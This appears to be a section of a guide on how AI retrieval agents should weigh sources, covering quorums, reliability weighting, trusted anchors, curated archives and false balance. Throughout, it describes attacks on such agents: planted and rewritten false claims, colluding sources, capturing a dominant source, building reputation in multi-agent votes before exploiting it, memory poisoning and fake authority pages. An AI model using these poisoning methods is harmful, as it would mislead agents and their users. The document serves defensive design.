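A designer can also set a stricter source requirement for training than for answering. A claim with one source can stay in a document store, where the agent can still find it and name the source, but stay out of the training data until it has independent support. Delaying training usually does less harm than delaying an answer a user needs, and someone can still delete the claim from the store if it turns out to be false.

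### The test on real articles

In their test on 15,084 real news articles, Metales and colleagues inserted the same kinds of claims and ran two detectors on the text, the word-for-word one and the entity-novelty test:

| Rule | True claims | Copied lies | Rewritten lies | Rewritten, with invented details | Lies by collusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi4, all reports | 51% | 57% | 67% | 67% | 62% |
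| phi4, one per chain | 49% | 9% | 14% | 34% | 61% |
| Llama 3.2, all reports | 34% | 56% | 62% | 62% | 30% |
| Llama 3.2, one per chain | 24% | 7% | 9% | 25% | 30% |
| Two chains, no judge | 50% | 1% | 10% | 45% | 99% |

The results for copied lies are too favourable, because the researchers had used the same detector to find the groups of copied articles. The results for rewritten lies don't have this problem, but they rest on only 20 sets of rewrites, which the researchers reused throughout the experiment. The judges also read only the claim and the outlet's name, not the rest of the article. Still, the rewrites mostly failed against the combined detectors, which is encouraging.

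Removing copies had almost no effect on collusion, because the detectors correctly treated the two sources as separate chains in 99% of cases. Llama 3.2 did slightly worse under this attack when copies were removed. It accepted as many lies as before but fewer true claims, so lies rose from 23% to 30% of the claims it accepted.

Raising the quorum to three would not solve this, because only 20% of the true claims in the stream had three independent sources and the colluders would need just one more partner. Metales and colleagues suggest also checking who owns the outlets, when they publish and which errors they share, though these checks would probably reveal little about two sources that cooperate only once.

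## Making exceptions for sources that rightly dominate

A rule that treats all origins alike will sometimes overrule the most reliable one. If the highways authority closes Tarn Bridge while three local websites still list it as open, following the majority will send the lorry to a closed bridge. Metales and colleagues lost up to 10 percentage points of true claims just by removing copies, which is a mild step, and a quorum can lose far more. A designer can recover some of these claims by making exceptions, but each exception lets one origin determine what the agent believes, so it needs a good reason.

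### Four reasons to let one source dominate

The strongest reason to exempt a source from the limit is that it creates the fact in question. A closure order is what legally closes a bridge, and an entry in the company register is what makes someone a registered director. Newspapers can only report such facts, so their reports cannot override the document. The agent may still read a forged or outdated copy, and the exception covers only the facts that the document creates. A company's filing may settle who its registered directors are, but the number of customers in the same filing is only the company's own claim.

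A source may also be the only one that observed something, such as the engineer who inspected a bridge. This explains why nobody else confirms the report but doesn't make it true. Curveball was the only person who claimed to have seen Iraq's mobile weapons plants. The agent can pass on such a claim with the source's name without accepting it.

Other sources deserve more influence because they are much more accurate than the rest. How much more influence they deserve depends on the numbers, as the next example shows.

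Finally, a source may be the first to report a story. That justifies only a temporary exception, since other reports should follow if the story is true and important. The agent can treat the claim as provisional and search again after a few hours.

### One good source against three weaker ones

Suppose one source answers a yes-or-no question correctly 95% of the time, and three others are each right 80% of the time. If the three err independently, the chance that at least two of them are right is:

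0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

An agent that followed this majority would be wrong 10.4% of the time, more than twice as often as one that followed the best source.

Now suppose an attacker captures the best source in a share c of cases, makes it give the wrong answer in those cases, and leaves the other three sources alone. The best source is then right 0.95 × (1 − c) of the time, which falls below 0.896 once c exceeds about 5.7%.

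That figure depends on several assumptions. The table changes one at a time:

| Change to the example | Majority right | Capture rate above which the majority does better |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.6% | 5.7% |
| The three sources all repeat one agency | 80% | 15.8% |
| Five weaker sources instead of three | 94.2% | 0.8% |
| Seven weaker sources instead of three | 96.7% | The majority is already better |
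| A captured answer does ten times the harm of an honest error | 89.6% | 0.5% |
| Attackers capture each weaker source as often as the best one | Falls as capture rises | Never |

In the last row, the majority never matches the dominant source because an attacker usually needs to control only one or two of the weaker sources, and honest errors in the others supply the remaining wrong answers. A small website is also often easier to take over than a national authority.

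The capture rate is also an average over many questions. Someone who wants to divert one large payment will attack the source for that payment, so a low average is weak evidence that the payment is safe. The calculation is more useful for routine questions than for the few an attacker would choose.

Real data show a similar trade-off, complicated by the fact that the more accurate sources did not cover every item. Li, Dong and colleagues (2015), in *Truth Finding on the Deep Web*, compared flight information from 38 websites in December 2011, using the airlines' own sites as the answer key. The most common value was right 86.4% of the time. The travel site Orbitz was right 98% of the time but covered only 87% of the items, so on its own it would have given the right value for about 85% of them. Airport websites were 94% accurate but covered 3% of the items.

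Removing sites that copied from others raised the accuracy of the most common value to 92.7%, so counting copies caused many of the majority's errors. A designer could use Orbitz where it had data and a vote that excludes the copying sites elsewhere. If that vote were as accurate where Orbitz had no data as it was overall, the combination would be right about 97% of the time.

### Weighting votes by reliability

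An agent can also let every source vote and give the better ones more weight. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, worked out the best weights for yes-or-no questions. A source that is right with probability p gets the weight

w = log(p ÷ (1 − p))

With natural logarithms, a source that is right 95% of the time gets a weight of 2.94, one that is right 80% of the time gets 1.39, and one that only guesses gets 0. These weights are optimal when the sources err independently, both answers are equally likely at the start, and the agent knows each source's accuracy (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013, *Consistency of weighted majority votes*).

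In the example, two weaker sources have a combined weight of 2.77 and three have 4.16. The weighted vote therefore follows the best source unless all three of the others disagree with it. These are the results when all four sources vote:

| Rule | Right | Tied | Wrong | Wrong when an attacker controls the best source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the best source | 95.0% | 0% | 5.0% | 100% |
| One vote each | 87.7% | 11.0% | 1.3% | 10.4% |
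| Reliability weights | 96.8% | 0% | 3.2% | 48.8% |

When every source gets an equal vote, the agent doesn't use what it knows about which sources are usually right. If four sources tie, the best one and a weaker one disagree with the other two, and the best source's side is correct 83% of the time. Weighting votes by reliability lets the agent use this information to settle every tie. But with equal votes, an agent can abstain on ties and give fewer wrong answers, which may suit a firm that makes payments.

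The last column shows that the weighted vote is wrong almost half the time when an attacker controls the best source. The danger grows with that source's estimated accuracy. Above about 98.5%, its weight exceeds that of the three others combined, so its answer always wins.

Accuracy is also difficult to estimate. A source that is right 95% of the time will get a perfect score on 20 test questions about 36% of the time, and the formula then gives it infinite weight. For small samples, Berend and Kontorovich analyse a simpler weight, the measured accuracy minus one half. A source with a perfect score gets a weight of 0.5, so two sources that score 80%, with weights of 0.3 each, can outvote it. This rule cannot take full advantage of a single excellent expert, as Berend and Kontorovich point out, but that is partly a benefit for a designer worried about capture.

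Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, estimate each source's accuracy without an answer key. Their system first has the sources vote equally on a set of test questions and scores each source by how often it agrees with the winning answers. It then uses the scores to weight the votes, and repeats the process until the weights settle. In their tests, weighted voting consistently gave more accurate answers than equal voting when the sources differed in reliability.

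A group of sources that give the same false answers could win the method's first round, where every vote counts equally, and end up with the highest weights. The system also sets the weights before anyone uses it, so a source that an attacker captures later keeps its influence.

### Building a reputation and then using it

Reputation gives an attacker a reason to be honest for a while. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied this in groups of AI agents that debate a question and then vote. In its example, three of the ten agents solving a geometry problem have built up strong reputations and now submit the same wrong answer. The other seven are right, but the three win if their combined weight is higher. With the weights above, three agents that had been right 90% of the time would outvote seven that had been right 70% of the time, by 6.6 to 5.9.

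MiniRep lowers an agent's weight when its current answer looks weak or suspicious, and caps the combined influence of agents that run on the same model. On a set of mathematics problems, it was right 62% of the time under attack, compared with 54% for the best alternative, and it also did better without an attack. Checking the current answer is probably easier in mathematics, where a model can work through a solution, than in news, where a false closure notice can look entirely normal.

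*Credibility Governance* (2026) also warns that attackers could build up credibility and then exploit it at a critical moment. It suggests limiting how fast credibility can grow, letting it decay, and auditing the most influential sources, but does not test these defences against that attack.

Using reputation only to adjust the search ranking slightly does little to avoid the problem. In *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), such a method reduced the average retrieval rate of planted documents only from 0.32 to 0.28, and an attacker who could label a false document as highly reliable would bypass it.

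In *Utility Under Attack* (2026), false entries making up 1.2% of an agent's memory cut its accuracy from 85% to 30%, even though the system had marked all of them as untrusted. Including trust in the ranking raised accuracy only to 32% at the default setting and 48% at a stronger one.

### Trusted anchors

Weights cannot help when only one source supplies a fact. Pandey and colleagues proved that no rule can then safely accept the fact from evidence alone. If a supplier's account number appears only on an invoice, rereading the invoice or finding another copy won't show whether an attacker has changed the number.

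Accepting the number requires assuming that one source, the trusted anchor, is not corrupt. The anchor is not counted in f, which is how many origins an attacker might control, so the guarantee offers no protection if the anchor fails. The designer has to make the assumption reasonable by other means.

Two anchors can make up for each other's gaps, as the bank's name check and the firm's list of approved payees do in Pandey and colleagues' payment system. When they removed the list, a fraudulent account whose name matched the supplier's got through. The designer should also name the anchors before the agent reads any untrusted document, because otherwise an attacker could plant a document that names a false one.

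The agent should reach an anchor through a fixed address and an authenticated connection, never through a search result that merely looks official. Chen and colleagues tested pages that imitated authoritative institutions. They assumed that the attacker could not publish on real government or university sites, so a list of exact addresses would have excluded all of those pages.

A source used as the anchor for one fact should not be treated as an anchor for everything else its owner publishes. The highways authority can be the anchor for whether a closure order is in force, but its estimate of the reopening date is still an ordinary prediction. It also helps to limit the harm a wrong anchor can do. Pandey and colleagues check that the amount on an invoice is no more than the authorised order plus a small tolerance, which limits how much the firm can lose but does not establish that the amount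 is correct.

**Reviewing an anchor.** A source can fail without being attacked. In the stock-market data that Li and colleagues collected in July 2011, the website StockSmart was right only 6% of the time because it had stopped updating its figures at the start of June. An agent that treated it as an anchor would have kept receiving well-formatted but outdated prices. Each anchor therefore needs a named person responsible for it, an expiry date, and an automatic check that its data is current.

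The designer can also compare an anchor with other sources on questions that several of them answer. If the anchor suddenly disagrees with the others, that is a reason to suspend it until someone finds out why. These shared questions may give the only early warning, because no comparison is possible on questions that only the anchor can answer.

### A curated collection against the open web

Some designers extend this kind of trust from single facts to a whole subject and let the agent read only a vetted collection. A 2026 audit measured the gains and losses of this approach at Evrópuvefur, an Icelandic service that answers questions about the European Union (EU). The service is government-funded but editorially independent, and it was preparing for a referendum on whether Iceland should resume talks on joining the EU.

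In *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini models answer 287 questions twice, once using only the service's archive and once searching the open web. The archive held about 670 relevant articles, which experts had written between 2011 and 2013. Five social-science students with a background in European affairs then reviewed 449 of the answers.

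| | Curated archive | Open web |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews in which the answer addressed the question | 48.5% | 91.5% |
| Answers with at least one flagged source | 6% | 35% |
| Publishable with minor edits, if it addressed the question | 87% | 72% |

The second row is not a fair comparison because reviewers could flag an archive article only as outdated, and a web page only as untrustworthy or irrelevant. Still, 87 of the 110 flags on web pages were for untrustworthiness. The archive's main weakness was coverage. When it lacked an answer, the model usually said so. This counts as a failure in the first row, but it is often what a public service should do.

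Web answers with a flagged source were not significantly worse than the others at addressing the question or reading well in Icelandic. A designer who checks only the finished answers would therefore miss problems with their sources.

The audit also shows that a list of approved sources must be enforced. The web version's instructions included a list of trusted websites to prefer. In a separate test, 21% of citations went to the listed websites when the list was in the prompt, compared with 12% when it wasn't. Software that filters the search results would directly control which websites the agent uses.

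Open search also doesn't guarantee that good sources are included. The web version did not cite RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster and most widely used news source, in any of its 287 answers. In the separate test, run a few days later with citations returned in a different format, the model cited RÚV 50 times whether or not the list was in the prompt. Small changes in the set-up seem to have mattered more than the instruction.

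Einarsson and colleagues suggest letting web answers fall back on the archive too. It would also be sensible to use the archive first and search the web only when the archive has no current answer. Einarsson and colleagues are wary of restricting a public service to approved sources, because whoever maintains the list gains editorial power over what citizens read.

### False balance

A source diversity requirement can also make a weak position look stronger than it is. Suppose an agent looks into whether a vaccine causes an illness. It finds six passages from a health authority that reviewed 40 studies and found no link, and one passage from each of four unconnected blogs that claim there is one. A cap of two passages per origin leaves two from the authority and four from the blogs. If each origin gets one vote instead, the blogs win four to one, because the authority's review of 40 studies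 counts as a single vote.

Journalists call the human version of this problem false balance, where a reporter gives two sides equal weight although nearly all the evidence supports one. *A dangerous balancing act* (Grimes, 2019) describes how climate-change denial received roughly as much coverage as the scientific consensus.

False balance has become much less common in newspaper coverage of climate change. McAllister, Daly and colleagues (2021), in *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?*, examined 4,856 articles from 2005 to 2019 in five countries. About nine in ten accurately described the human contribution to climate change, according to Lab Manager's *Majority of Climate Change News Coverage Now Accurate*, which also notes that a much-cited 2004 study used data ending in 2002. False balance persists elsewhere, though. *Paracetamol in pregnancy*, a medical review, finds it in coverage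 of a September 2025 announcement, where reports presented the US President's warnings and scientists' rebuttals as two equal sides.

*Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* describes an experiment in which a falsely balanced article about climate change lowered people's estimates of how much scientists agree. Explaining the effect of such articles beforehand protected readers, and information about the actual consensus worked best. A language model may respond differently from the people tested, but a falsely balanced answer from an agent could well mislead its readers in the same way.

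Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020), in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, describe an alternative in which journalists give each position as much weight as its evidence deserves. An agent can do something similar by following the references in the health authority's summary, grouping papers that come from the same study, and counting the separate studies. It should read some of the studies itself, because the authority chose which to include and could have misdescribed them. For the blogs, it should check what each writer observed or measured, because four people who repeat a suspicion add no independent evidence, even if they have never met.

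A quorum should at least count sources of evidence rather than holders of an opinion, although this requires judgement and an attacker can invent studies as well as blogs. In its answer, the agent should also describe how much evidence each side has, instead of only saying that "sources disagree".

### Comparing the exception policies

Designers have four main ways to make an exception:

| Policy | Best suited to | What an attacker needs | Main cost |
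|---|---|---|---|
| Allowlist by fact type | Facts that a source constitutes | Control of a listed source or of the agent's connection to it | Someone has to maintain the list |
| Higher cap for vetted sources | Sources that are much more accurate | A page on a vetted site | More influence for any error on that site |
| Labelled single-source answer | Sole observers and breaking news | A subject that nobody else covers | The reader has to judge the source |
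| Human approval | Costly or irreversible actions | A story that also deceives the reviewer | Delay and staff time |

An allowlist by fact type is the narrowest exception, since an entry such as "highways authority, closure orders" gives the authority no special weight on anything else. It works badly when new sources appear often because, as the payment tests showed, a strict list can block every legitimate supplier not yet on it.

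**A higher cap for vetted sources** lets a good site keep some of the slots that would otherwise go to worse ones. If the agent normally accepts two passages from each origin, it might accept four out of ten from a vetted one. The vetted share should stay below half. Otherwise the source alone can determine the answer, as an anchor can, but without the protections that apply to anchors.

Vetting should also distinguish between sections of a website. In the Icelandic audit, reviewers flagged several pages on the mainstream news site Vísir as untrustworthy. All of them were opinion pieces from the public, which Vísir keeps in a separate section. A higher cap for the whole site would have applied to those pieces as well as to its journalism.

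In a **labelled single-source answer**, the agent gives the claim, names the source, and says it found no independent confirmation. Readers still get useful information and can decide whether to rely on it. The label offers no protection if the agent itself acts on the claim, or if another agent copies the claim without the label. Einarsson and colleagues, who favour showing readers where answers come from, acknowledge that nobody has yet tested how such disclosures would affect users of their service.

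Newsrooms often require a senior editor's permission to run a single-source story, and an agent can likewise ask for human approval before relying on one source. The reviewer needs a separate way to check the evidence. If the source is an invoice, for example, the reviewer can call the supplier on a number the firm already has, since rereading the invoice would only give them the same evidence as the agent.

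Approval can also be expensive and inconsistent. The Icelandic reviewers earned about €10 per answer, and when two of them assessed the same answer, they agreed only weakly on whether it was publishable. If most of an agent's facts have only one source, as with the sanctions lists, reviewers will get so many requests that they may start approving them automatically.

The policies can work together. For Tarn Bridge, the firm could make the highways authority an anchor for closure orders. If the *Valley Herald* reports an order that the authority has not yet published, the agent can give the dispatcher a labelled warning and hold the lorry until a person phones the authority. A false report in the *Herald* can then delay a journey but cannot send a lorry to a closed bridge.

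### The case for strict caps and the case against

The best argument for strict caps is that an exception shows an attacker which source to target. Honest sources make mistakes at unpredictable times, but an attacker can wait for an important question, so a long record of accuracy is weak evidence that the source will be reliable then. The attacker may even have built that record to prepare for the attack. Exceptions also tend to accumulate, because each one saves time immediately while the added risk stays hidden until an attack. A designer who allows no exceptions loses some true claims but knows that no single origin can settle a question.

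The best argument against caps is that they move trust from a strong source to weaker ones, which may be easier to capture. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of capturing the best source and must capture two of three weaker sources to control their majority. If the attacker's chance of capturing each weaker source is independent and above about 6%, the majority is the easier target. Even without an attack, the majority will be wrong more often than the best source. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, three planted pages that seemed independent succeeded more often on average than one forged authority, so faking variety can be the more effective attack.

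Whether to make an exception depends on whether the designer can reliably identify the strong source and protect the connection to it. Designers can often do both for a bank's account check or an official register, and a narrow exception is then safer than a vote among websites. This is much harder for a reputable news outlet, because the agent can't tell an honest scoop from a planted one. For news reports, the cap should normally still apply to any action that is hard to reverse, but the agent can still pass a lone report to the user with a label.
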